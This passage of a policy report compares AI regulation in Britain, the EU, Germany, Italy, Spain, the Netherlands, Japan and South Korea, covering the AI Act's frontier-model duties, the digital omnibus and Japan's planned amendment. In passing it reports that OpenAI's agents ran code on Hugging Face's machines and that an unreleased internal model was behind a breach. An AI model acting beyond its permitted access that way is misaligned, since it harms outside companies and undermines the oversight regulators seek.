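His reasons for putting international rules first are fairly clear from what he and his officials have said. The risks cross borders, and the Cabinet Office says no country can tackle them alone. He also sees Britain as unusually well placed to bring other countries together because it is a close American ally with ties to the EU, China and India. On the gravest dangers, his argument is the stronger one, because a British statute would not reach the labs' work abroad or stop a criminal overseas from using a model against a British ministry. A ban on developing superintelligence in Britain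 would fall mainly on Google DeepMind, which could move the work to another country.

American law could also conflict with British requirements. If a British law had required Anthropic to give AISI the two models covered by the export order of 12 June, the company might have had to break one country's law to obey the other's.

The committee has the stronger case on harms within Britain. If an employer uses an opaque system to discipline staff, or a person can't find out why software turned them down, Parliament can deal with it now, while the G20 won't. The committee is also right about AISI. A lab that withholds a model from the institute currently breaks no law, whatever it promised in 2023. The fact that AI risks cross borders doesn't justify leaving this access voluntary in Britain.

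Some of the committee's other ideas are more doubtful. In *AI & Human Rights*, the lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) warned that a single regulator for every industry might lack the specialist knowledge to judge AI in both hospitals and law firms, and that an act would take time to draft. At least 13 British regulators already deal with AI in some way. Several of them told the committee in February that new powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

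A much shorter bill would avoid most of these problems. It could do what Labour promised in 2024 and require the few companies with the most powerful models to submit them to AISI before release, except where another country's law forbids it. Civil liberties groups would still want the provisions it left out, and one witness told the committee that a bill limited to "tomorrow's models" would do nothing about systems already in use. But the shorter bill would not compete with the Manchester Compact. Burnham will be asking the rest of the G20 to accept that independent experts should check the labs, and he would find it easier to persuade them if British law already required this.

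## Germany and the European Union: a binding law and the pressure to loosen it

The European Union already has roughly the law that Labour promised British voters in 2024. Its AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on frontier labs. The Commission has the legal powers that Britain's expert testers lack, but it has far fewer testers. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and much of European industry pressed for a looser Act in the months before that date. They got much of what they wanted, but very little of it concerned frontier models.

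### How the Act treats the most capable models

The AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and another for the general-purpose models that companies build such systems on. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Heavier duties apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which in practice means that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

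The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is only a quick way of finding such models. Under Article 51, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). A company whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that the model is not that capable (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can change the threshold without passing a new law (European Commission, answers to common questions).

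A company whose model qualifies must notify the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, "without delay", as EUbusiness puts it. Article 55 then gives it four duties:

- Evaluate the model, including by attacking it deliberately to find its weaknesses.
- Assess and reduce the systemic risks it creates.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office promptly.
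- Protect the model and the equipment it runs on against theft and attack.

The risks that concern the Commission include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act does not require a licence, so a lab can release its model without the Commission's prior approval.

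### The code of practice

Article 55 is short, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice that explains how a company can comply. The code appeared in July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A lab that follows the safety chapter writes a framework defining the risks it would not accept, and sends the AI Office a report on each new model by the time of release. It normally also has to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when it cannot find a suitable one. The deadline for reporting an incident ranges from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to fifteen days.

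Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they have to obey the Act either way. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that signatories can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories.

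The European Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, along with Germany's Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained of "overreach" in the rest. Meta refused to sign, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path". TechInformed found no Chinese company on the list.

Google's signature matters because the company stayed out of Macron's Paris Call. EU rules on testing and incident reporting apply to its Gemini models regardless of its position on the Call, and they also apply to models that Meta or a Chinese lab offers in Europe.

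The law has a significant gap, though, because its duties apply only to models that a company puts on the EU market. The preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes if they are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Act covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, since the model was internal but the attack harmed an outside company. The question will come up again because the labs now use their strongest models internally for some time before release.

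### What the Commission has enforced

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only encourage compliance. It can now demand documents, access and evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with $100 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $3 billion. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

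The AI Office used these powers within a month to send its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because the firm represents model providers in dealings with the Office.

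One set of requests, on safety and security, covered how companies protect their models, whether outsiders evaluate them and how they are monitored after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

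A company must answer such a request, and the text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page provides for fines if the answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If the answers do not settle the matter, the Office can evaluate the model itself.

On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had made news again that month, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), he added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had never before publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. The threat is credible against a model that customers use over the internet, but it would do little about open-weight models or a model that a lab uses only in its own research.

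The Commission has not announced a fine, a recall or a finding that any lab broke the frontier rules. Four months is a short time for a regulator, so it is hard to tell yet how strict the Commission will be. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expects orders to correct problems to outnumber large fines in the first year, as happened with the EU's data protection law. He argued in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop using a system until its maker proves compliance could hurt more than a fine.

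A shortage of staff may limit the AI Office more than the law does. In the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, members of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules on advanced models. Agence Europe reported that about 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Office now has help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

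The Office also depends on people telling it what happens inside the labs. It has an anonymous whistleblower channel and another channel for businesses that build on a lab's model. Its public complaints tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, so a citizen who suspects a lab of hiding an incident cannot report it there.

### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through the digital omnibus, which changes several laws at once. The European Parliament passed the AI part on 16 June 2026, while the G7 leaders were meeting at Evian, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. The Council, where the national governments vote, approved it on 29 June. The most important changes were to dates:

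| Part of the AI Act | Before the omnibus | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as hiring software | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | Rules apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Rules apply from 2 August 2027 | Rules apply from 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | High-risk rules apply directly | Safety rules come through separate machinery law |
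| Models with systemic risk | Enforcement from 2 August 2026 | No change |

The omnibus also extended the lighter paperwork for small firms to somewhat larger ones, which the Commission expected to help 8,250 more companies. It narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so that AI that only assists a user or improves performance does not automatically count as high-risk. Lawmakers also tightened the law by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

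The package slightly strengthened the supervision of frontier labs. The AI Office gained sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, so it can supervise a lab's chatbot or agent as well as the model underneath. It may also carry out remote or on-site inspections for this, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

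The Commission had a respectable reason for the delay, since the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to comply with the high-risk rules were not ready. But people who believe that software unfairly rejected their job application will have to wait sixteen months longer for the protections. The late standards also do not explain why machinery left the direct regime altogether, which DLA Piper calls a "major structural change" for industrial companies.

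European industry asked for the AI Act to be loosened. The head of Siemens, Roland Busch, said that unless the Act changed, his company would direct most of a planned €1 billion of AI investment to the United States and China, according to junge Welt's *Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«*. The German electrical and digital industry association, ZVEI, complained that manufacturers faced double regulation because product safety laws already covered their machines. That argument is fairly strong for machine tools but much weaker for hiring software, which no comparable product safety regime covers.

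The executives who asked for a pause in July 2025 also wanted it to cover the rules for general-purpose models, but they did not get that. Few European companies would have gained much from it. It would have helped foreign competitors more than Siemens, because most of the developers with the heaviest duties are American or Chinese.

### What Merz wants

At the Hannover Messe, a large industrial trade fair, on 19 April 2026, Merz promised to try to free industrial AI from the "corset" of EU regulation, according to heise online's *Chancellor Merz*. He said Brussels had planned the rules years earlier without anticipating how widely companies would use AI. Reuters' *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (2026) reported that he thought factories needed more freedom than consumer applications. Negotiators agreed the omnibus less than three weeks later. Merz got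 the exemption for machinery, but medical devices, lifts and toys stayed in the Act, with a mechanism to remove overlaps.

In March his digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had told parliament about a Munich founder whose AI made production up to 20% more efficient. The founder's first customer was American, he said, because the legal framework there was faster (Wildberger, 2026, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger*). This story is a weak argument against the Act's high-risk rules, which did not yet apply to anyone. Uncertainty about future rules may have deterred German customers, but so may many other things.

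Merz set out the rest of his programme on 20 April, in a speech to "Made for Germany", a group of well over 100 companies that have pledged to invest more than €800 billion. He thanked Busch as the representative of its founders. He said Germany and Europe needed "sovereign access" to every part of the AI supply chain, from chips and cloud services to models and data, and that computing capacity and language models alone would not be enough. By 2030 he wants to double the connected capacity of German data centres, and at least quadruple the part that serves AI and other high-performance computing. Merz (2026), in *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz*, also acknowledged that many people feared for their jobs, but said the question was no longer whether to want AI. Germany shut its last nuclear plants in 2023, so finding steady low-carbon power for those data centres will be harder than in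 France.

At the government's Digital Summit in Berlin on 2 November, Merz said more about safety than he had before. He said Germany had created an AI safety institute because security and trust were a considerable "locational advantage", which makes the institute sound like part of economic policy (Presse Augsburg, *Digitalgipfel*). He saw no reason for haste at any price and spoke of the rhythm of human life (Rhein-Zeitung, *Merz*, 2026). But he also said that decline was certain if Germany refused the technology (Krone, *Deutschland will KI in der Industrie vorantreiben*). Wildberger told the same conference that the biggest risk was moving too slowly.

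Six weeks earlier Merz had signed the Call for Control. Germany and Canada were the only G7 countries on the original list of signatories, which the President of Finland published. Signing was consistent with Merz's campaign to loosen the AI Act, because a government can sensibly want light rules for a model that helps a factory predict when a bearing will fail and strict rules for one that can break into a ministry. But signing required little of Germany, which has no lab close to the frontier and is already subject to EU law that imposes much of what the Call asks for. To require independent testing before release, as the Call demands, the EU would have to rewrite the Act, and Merz has put his effort into making it lighter.

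Christoph Neuberger, director of the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin centre for research on digital society, disputes that strong regulation must hurt Europe's competitiveness. He told Deutschlandfunk (*Merz*, 2026) that a balanced legal framework could become an advantage and that other countries could take the AI Act as a model. There is little evidence for either side, because the Act's most burdensome rules for ordinary businesses have never applied.

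### German companies and the American labs

On 26 September 2025 Merz said that Germany was "far too dependent" on American software and that Europe needed its own data centres. He spoke at a summit run by the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl and has a growing cloud business, according to Reuters' *Germany's Merz says Europe still far too dependent on software from US* (2025). Two days earlier SAP and OpenAI had announced "OpenAI for Germany", a plan to offer OpenAI's models to German public bodies from 2026. The service is to run in German data centres operated by Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft technology.

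Under that arrangement, German officials' data would stay in Germany under German law, but the model would still be American. An order like the one that cut off Fable 5 in June could stop the supply of new versions. The deal therefore falls short of Merz's demand for sovereign access to "models" as well as data centres.

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would open an office in Munich, where OpenAI already had one. In January 2026 the insurer Allianz agreed to a partnership with Anthropic. Deutsche Telekom built an AI data centre in Munich with Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Chancellor Merz in Berlin in June 2025.

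In 2026, Canada's Cohere bought Heidelberg's Aleph Alpha, the one lab that many Germans had hoped would compete with the Americans, according to the Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Cohere sells itself as a sovereign alternative and promises customers ownership of their models and data. Depending on Canada is less risky for Berlin than depending on the United States, but Aleph Alpha's owner is still foreign.

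Merz met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis at the Evian lunch, but he has mostly spoken publicly about AI to industrial audiences. The changes he sought in Brussels were the ones German manufacturers wanted. He has also worked closely with Macron. In November 2025, when the Commission proposed the omnibus, the two appeared together at a digital sovereignty summit in Berlin, and heise online's *Sovereignty Summit* described them as trying to push the Commission forward.

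### The Dublin meeting and the €500 billion

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Arthur Mensch of Mistral described the difficulty of building up European capabilities, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose neural network research contributed to modern AI, spoke about the technology's social and security consequences. The meeting was informal, so nobody expected decisions.

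Von der Leyen named three priorities afterwards: getting businesses to use AI quickly and widely, strengthening Europe's own technology, and setting clear rules that build trust. Yeni Şafak's *AB'nin yapay zeka için en az 500 milyar avroya ihtiyacı var* quotes her as wanting to take AI "from the screen to the real world". In 2025, 37% of EU companies used AI on average, compared with 66% in Finland. She has appointed Jim Snabe as special envoy for industrial AI, to focus on five sectors where the technology could do most good. Like Merz, she thinks Europe's best chance of catching up lies in its factories and their data. She had also signed the Call for Control on the Commission's behalf, so her position combines binding rules for the labs with help for the companies that use their products.

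The Commission's main project is expanding computing power. Researchers and start-ups can already use publicly funded supercomputers through 19 "AI factories". The seven planned gigafactories would be big enough to train advanced models, and von der Leyen expects to raise about €30 billion for them from public and private sources. In February 2025 she had spoken of four for €20 billion. But Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, described the plan as stalled. According to Arab48's *قمة أوروبية تبحث تحديات الذكاء الاصطناعي واستثمارات بـ500 مليار يورو* (2026), which cites Reuters, the member states disagree about how much of the EU's 2028–2034 budget should go to competitiveness.

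Von der Leyen estimated that technological sovereignty, including chip manufacturing, computing capacity and advanced models, would cost at least €500 billion in total, according to Report.az's *Costa* (2026). Most of that money does not yet exist, but she promised a financing proposal and wants private investors to supply a large part. The gigafactories, like France's Alice Recoque, would rely mostly on American processors. The EU will probably miss its 2023 Chips Act target of 20% of the world semiconductor market by 2030, and the Commission is preparing a new version of the act.

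The leaders discussed AI's risks, including threats to children, elections and cybersecurity, and the market power of a few technology companies, but gave no new instructions on frontier models. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*, António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, said they would return to AI on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen in Belgium. He also said AI's effects on society would be the main theme of a social summit later that year. At that pace, the leaders will probably still be debating the money when the AI Office makes its first important decisions about the labs.

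### Italy, Spain and the Netherlands

Italy has prioritised protecting individuals from harm. In September 2025 its parliament passed the EU's first comprehensive national AI law, which Giorgia Meloni's government had proposed. The law makes the harmful spread of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) a crime punishable by one to five years in prison. Meloni herself had sued two men over pornographic deepfakes of her. The law also requires children under 14 to have a parent's consent to use AI, and keeps doctors, judges and other professionals responsible for decisions that AI informs. It authorises up to €1 billion of state-backed investment in AI, cybersecurity and related technology companies. It adds no duties for frontier labs, leaving their regulation to the EU. Meloni was not among the leaders who launched the Call for Control.

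Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, did sign. His government has been among the most willing in Europe to confront technology companies, particularly over children. In February 2026 he announced plans to ban social media for under-16s and to hold executives criminally liable for illegal content on their platforms. His government also asked prosecutors to investigate X, Meta and TikTok over AI-generated child abuse images. The Commission had opened its own investigation of X's chatbot, Grok, a month earlier. Spain was also the first EU country to create a dedicated AI supervision agency, and it has paid for ALIA, a family of open models trained to work well in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. ALIA is meant to make public services less dependent on foreign models that work worse in languages their developers neglect, and it was not designed to rival GPT-6 and will not do so.

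The Netherlands is the only one of the three with real power over frontier AI, because ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell these machines to China, and since 2023 it has also required export licences for some older ones. Amodei wants the controls tightened further. The National reported in December that a new measure he supports, aimed at China's access to chips, faced opposition in the Netherlands.

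The Dutch have good reasons to object. China bought about a third of ASML's machines by value in 2025, and banning more of them would encourage Chinese firms to develop their own. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, in the autumn of 2025, Beijing blocked exports of the company's chips, and carmakers across Europe soon ran short. ASML also helps fund European AI as a large investor in Mistral.

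Amodei could reply that a slowdown is impossible if China can catch up during it, and that the Netherlands is one of very few countries able to prevent that. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call, which would require almost nothing of the Netherlands compared with tighter chip controls. Those controls would have a cost that Dutch voters could measure, and the safety benefit would depend on American labs using the extra time to slow down.

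## Japan: promotion first, with a review of its AI law under way

Japan also has a national AI law, but it sets no fines for companies that ignore it. Parliament passed the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September 2025. Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, has treated AI mainly as a way to make Japan richer and stronger. By November 2026, however, her government was drafting an amendment that would put binding duties on the most capable AI services, including foreign ones.

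### A law without fines

The Act mostly organises the government. It created an AI strategy headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet and chaired by the prime minister, and it requires a national AI plan. Of its 28 articles, only Article 7 really applies to companies, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026). Businesses that use AI must cooperate with national and local policy, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing. In December 2025 the headquarters added voluntary guidelines on the proper development and use of AI.

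Under Article 16, officials can gather information, analyse cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, and then offer companies guidance and advice or take "other necessary measures". Police and prosecutors can also use ordinary criminal law, for instance against someone who writes a computer virus with generative AI.

*中間とりまとめ* (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, 2025), the interim report of the expert panels that designed the law, explains why the law has no fines. The experts wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and thought it was lagging. They accepted that penalties make rules easier to enforce. But a law with penalties has to define exactly what it forbids, which takes time, and AI changes quickly. They also argued that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a strict rule might put them off harmless projects. They therefore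 wanted to regulate by law only where companies could not be expected to act voluntarily.

In a 17-country survey that the panels cited, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country, and 77% wanted regulation. The interim report also has a table of AI's possible harms and the existing laws that deal with them. It lists at least one law each for fraud, copyright infringement and carbon emissions from training, but none for people losing control of an AI as capable as a human, a gap the Act did not fill.

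### From "counteroffensive" to loss of control

Takaichi's early speeches on AI focused on national strength. On 19 December 2025 she told the strategy headquarters that "AI will dictate our national power" and that government and business should "launch a counteroffensive", according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*. She promised more than ¥1 trillion (about $6 billion) for AI and planned to give over 100,000 officials access to Gennai, the government's own generative AI tool.

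The government rewrote its first AI plan after about six months. According to Jiji Press' *Japan seeks global alliance with developers to curb AI risks*, the June 2026 draft warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks with Claude Mythos in mind. It assigned Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024, to evaluate models' hacking ability. 아시아투데이's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력* reported that the institute would seek access to the newest models through developers and foreign governments.

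Takaichi presented the finished plan on 10 July, and the cabinet adopted it four days later. Most of her speech was about "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines, and "vertical AI", which companies build for a particular sector. She wanted public and private money to go to fields where Japan could compete internationally, was short of workers, or had a strategic need, such as defence. She also acknowledged new risks, according to 首相官邸's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026), her office's record of the meeting. She announced a review of the AI Act and related rules so that the government could evaluate high-performance models, and promised to strengthen the institute. OpenAI's agents began running code on Hugging Face's machines a day later, so the breach cannot have prompted the review.

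Japan's focus on robots is partly a response to its dependence on American models. Masaaki Taira, a senior politician in Takaichi's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), helped write the party's AI policy paper of May 2026. In the interview *Япония переходит к активной киберзащите*, he compared the order that cut off Fable 5 with a closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Oil importers could live on their reserves for months, he said, but access to an American model would end at once. He still did not want an entirely Japanese rival to Google's Gemini. He thought Japanese companies would struggle to match Gemini, and a rival would still need imported chips. He preferred to back models that combine vision, language and movement, in the hope that other countries would depend on Japan for them. This might give Japan bargaining power, but it would not replace Fable 5 for a ministry or bank that lost access.

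Loss of control entered the discussion in the autumn. In October, a paper for a new government council on AI and digital reform raised the possibility of rapid recursive self-improvement (春夏冬, 2026, *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合 改革原則や実装計画、年末に中間整理*). On 9 November, at Macron's meeting on AI security, Takaichi named loss of control and cyberattacks as new security challenges that cross borders. Twenty-one months earlier, the government's experts had found no Japanese law that dealt with loss of control.

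### What the review would change

The idea of having Japan's institute test frontier models came from the LDP. In December 2025 a party subcommittee published 自由民主党's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), an urgent proposal that used Britain's AISI as its benchmark. The subcommittee wanted developers around the world to ask the Japanese institute to evaluate their models before release. The institute would at first have to rely on other public agencies and private organisations, and build up its own technical capacity later. Testing would be by agreement, as in Britain, and would need no new law.

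The review of the Act began without a deadline but soon moved quickly. On 22 October the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, told the AI minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, to carry it out, and expected details on AI governance only after New Year. A working group of seven, mostly academics and lawyers, first met on 28 October and had an outline by 18 November. The government's AI strategy panel presented a draft on 27 November. A public consultation comes next, and the government aims to submit a bill to the ordinary session of parliament in 2027, according to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026).

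The strongest argument for the change is that voluntary cooperation has already failed at least once. Some companies would not cooperate when officials used Article 16 to investigate, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's account of the outline, *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The government has not named the companies or said what it was asking about. Members of the working group also pointed out that Article 16 applies only after someone's rights have been harmed, and that industry-specific laws mostly cover the use of AI and leave out the development and testing of models, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

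The working group limited the amendment to high-performance AI and to severe risks such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI that behaves in unexpected ways. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover everything else. This is consistent with a statement that G20 innovation ministers, including Japan's, had adopted in the United States on 2 September. According to Jiji Press' *ＡＩ開発規制を抑制*, the ministers wanted new AI rules only where existing ones left gaps.

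| Question | Proposal in the November drafts | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties? | Providers of high-performance AI services with enough users in Japan, wherever they are based | The thresholds for performance and users |
| What must they do? | Prevent answers that help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and report serious harm or a concrete risk of it | The reporting deadline (the draft cites 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois) |
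| How would the state enforce this? | A recommendation, then an order, then a penalty for defying the order or refusing to report | The size of the penalty |
| Could officials inspect a company? | The government would consider whether it needs the power | Whether to create it, and how to protect trade secrets |
| What would the AI Safety Institute do? | Take on a wider role, possibly including technical investigations | How much wider |

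The drafters call the penalties "indirect". A company that neglected its safeguards would be fined only if it also defied an order or refused to report. That makes the draft a weak deterrent, but it does address the problem officials had actually faced, which was companies refusing to answer them. The newspaper Nikkei reported a maximum fine of ¥100 million (about $627,000), although the draft gives no figure. That would be trivial for Google or OpenAI, and it is far below the EU's maximum fine. Japan would have to rely more on the embarrassment of a public order than on the fine.

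Deciding which models count as high-performance will also be difficult. The group looked at the computation thresholds in EU and American law, but one member said that the computation needed would keep falling and that Japan should also measure what a model can do. That would require an institute with the ability to measure it. Other members asked how the law could deal with an open-weight model whose developer nobody can identify, and whether the state should be able to issue emergency orders or punish some conduct immediately. The November drafts reject direct penalties for developing or using AI.

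The drafts are least clear on Takaichi's original aim of letting the government evaluate models. None of the five items in the 18 November outline would require developers to submit a model for testing before release. If the bill stays that way, Japan's institute will still need a lab's permission to examine an unreleased closed model, though it will know more about what goes wrong after release. VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* reported that Akihisa Shiozaki, a deputy minister in the Cabinet Office, described the aim as making sure the state can collect information about AI when necessary or in an emergency, which is considerably less than testing every frontier model in advance.

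### What the labs asked for

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and the Japanese arms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Sakana's and OpenAI's submissions are confidential.

Anthropic asked for more regulation than the Act contains. It said voluntary efforts by developers were insufficient and supported clear rules and government oversight for frontier developers only. Those developers would have to report serious incidents and publish a risk report every six months. Anthropic also wanted one evaluation and one report to count in several countries, and proposed that a report to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process should satisfy Japanese law. Companies can already report to the process voluntarily, so the proposal would save them paperwork and give the process legal weight in Japan for the first time.

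Google warned against a "rigid approach" and opposed duties that apply before release. It wanted any mandatory incident reports to be mainly for incidents that had caused serious damage in Japan. The drafters gave it part of what it wanted, since the outline contains no duty to test before release and promises to avoid duplicate paperwork. But they also want reports when there is a concrete risk of serious harm. SB Intuitions, part of the SoftBank group, worried that only Japanese companies would bear the burden if the state could not enforce the rules abroad. The drafters responded by explicitly covering foreign services, although that will not by itself make foreign companies obey Japanese orders.

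### Why Japan did not sign the Paris Call

Takaichi joined Macron's meeting online on 9 November. In a post on X that ASCII (2026) reproduced in full, she wrote that countries shared the goal of making frontier AI safe but could reach it in various ways, including different forms of oversight. She wanted international discussion of how to combine innovation with safety. Japan then stayed out of the Paris Call.

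Kihara told reporters the next day that the government was still considering its response in light of international discussions and should not prejudge any approach at this stage. This position has some merit. Jiji Press reported that the French government had announced the meeting only late in the previous week, which left little time to clear a text with several ministries. The working group had not yet discussed its first draft, so a promise on incident reporting might have looked like a decision made in advance.

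Sakana AI signed the Paris Call without waiting for the Japanese government, but the Call is not binding and its signatories did not choose a particular form of oversight. Less than three weeks after the Call, Japan had a draft that would make incident reports compulsory, which goes further than anything the governments promised in Paris.

Japan also has its own scheme to protect, the Hiroshima process. By May 2024 Japan had gathered 49 countries and regions into a group that supports it. The Paris Call builds on the Hiroshima process, so signing would not have contradicted it. But if the signatories' common evaluations succeed, labs and governments may have less reason to use the Hiroshima process. Takaichi told the Paris meeting that she would urge other countries to make effective use of it as AI raised new problems.

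She also wants to host an AI summit. In December 2025 she told officials to arrange one as early as possible. She repeated the instruction in July, and in November she was still promising an early summit without giving a date. Like Burnham, she may prefer to save Japan's commitments for a meeting she chairs. Not signing the French text might also make it easier to bring in the United States, which did not sign either. Kihara gave neither reason, so both are inferences, but they explain the decision better than a wish to avoid prejudging a voluntary text.

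The decision means the Paris signatories will design the common tests without the Japanese government. Japan can still influence the work through its institute, which belongs to the international network of testing bodies that the signatories intend to build on.

Takaichi had domestic reasons to attend Macron's meeting, even though she did not sign. She had drawn criticism for missing a G7 leaders' video call that began at 9.30 p.m. on 2 October. Kihara said she took part in Macron's meeting because it was important to explain Japan's thinking and efforts.

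### Meetings with Altman, Son, Amodei and the robot makers

Japanese prime ministers have been easy for American labs to reach. Altman met Fumio Kishida in Tokyo in April 2023, a month before Japan launched the Hiroshima process, and said afterwards that OpenAI was considering an office there. The company opened one a year later.

Altman returned in February 2025 and, with Masayoshi Son, the founder of SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, met Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister. On the same day OpenAI and SoftBank announced a joint venture to sell OpenAI's technology to Japanese businesses, and SoftBank said its group would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products. The expert panels published their case against broad regulation the next day. They had agreed their conclusions on 26 December, according to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024), so the meeting cannot have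 shaped them.

Amodei met Takaichi in October 2025, about a week after she took office, when Anthropic was opening its Tokyo office. The company signed a memorandum with Japan's AI Safety Institute to cooperate on evaluating AI. The LDP wanted the institute to reach agreements like this with all the main developers. The arrangement depends on Anthropic remaining willing to cooperate.

Domestic robotics companies met Takaichi on 12 November 2026, the day after the working group questioned the labs. They asked for support from research through to mass production, faster development of a Japanese AI platform, a government scheme for pooling data, and several years of help for the first buyers of their robots. Takaichi told them that robots would relieve labour shortages without taking people's jobs, and repeated her government's targets of 10 million AI robots in use by 2040 and more than 30%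 of the world market, worth ¥20 trillion. According to 首相官邸's *フィジカルＡＩ関連企業との意見交換会* (2026), her office's account of the meeting, she instructed her growth strategy minister, Minoru Kiuchi, to write their requests into the national growth plan and specify how much money the state would need to provide.

The government had already started removing obstacles for these companies. In June Takaichi complained that existing rules restricted even trials of walking robots on pavements, according to 首相官邸's *規制改革推進会議* (2026). In August the National Police Agency revised its standards for road permits so that companies could test the robots in public.

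## South Korea: a comprehensive AI law and a drive to become a leading AI power

South Korea's AI law, unlike Japan's, includes fines, but the largest is only ₩30 million (about $20,000). The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol tried to impose martial law, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. By then Korea had a new president, Lee Jae-myung, who wanted the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, which in practice means third place behind the United States and China.

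### What the AI Basic Act requires

The Act regulates three kinds of AI. The last column shows how the science ministry interpreted the law when it took effect, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

| Kind of AI | Main duties | What it covered in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI, used where a decision can seriously affect people's safety or rights | Human oversight, notice to users, explanations, a risk-management plan and records | No service in Korea |
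| High-performance AI, meaning the largest models | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and report the results to the ministry | No model anywhere |
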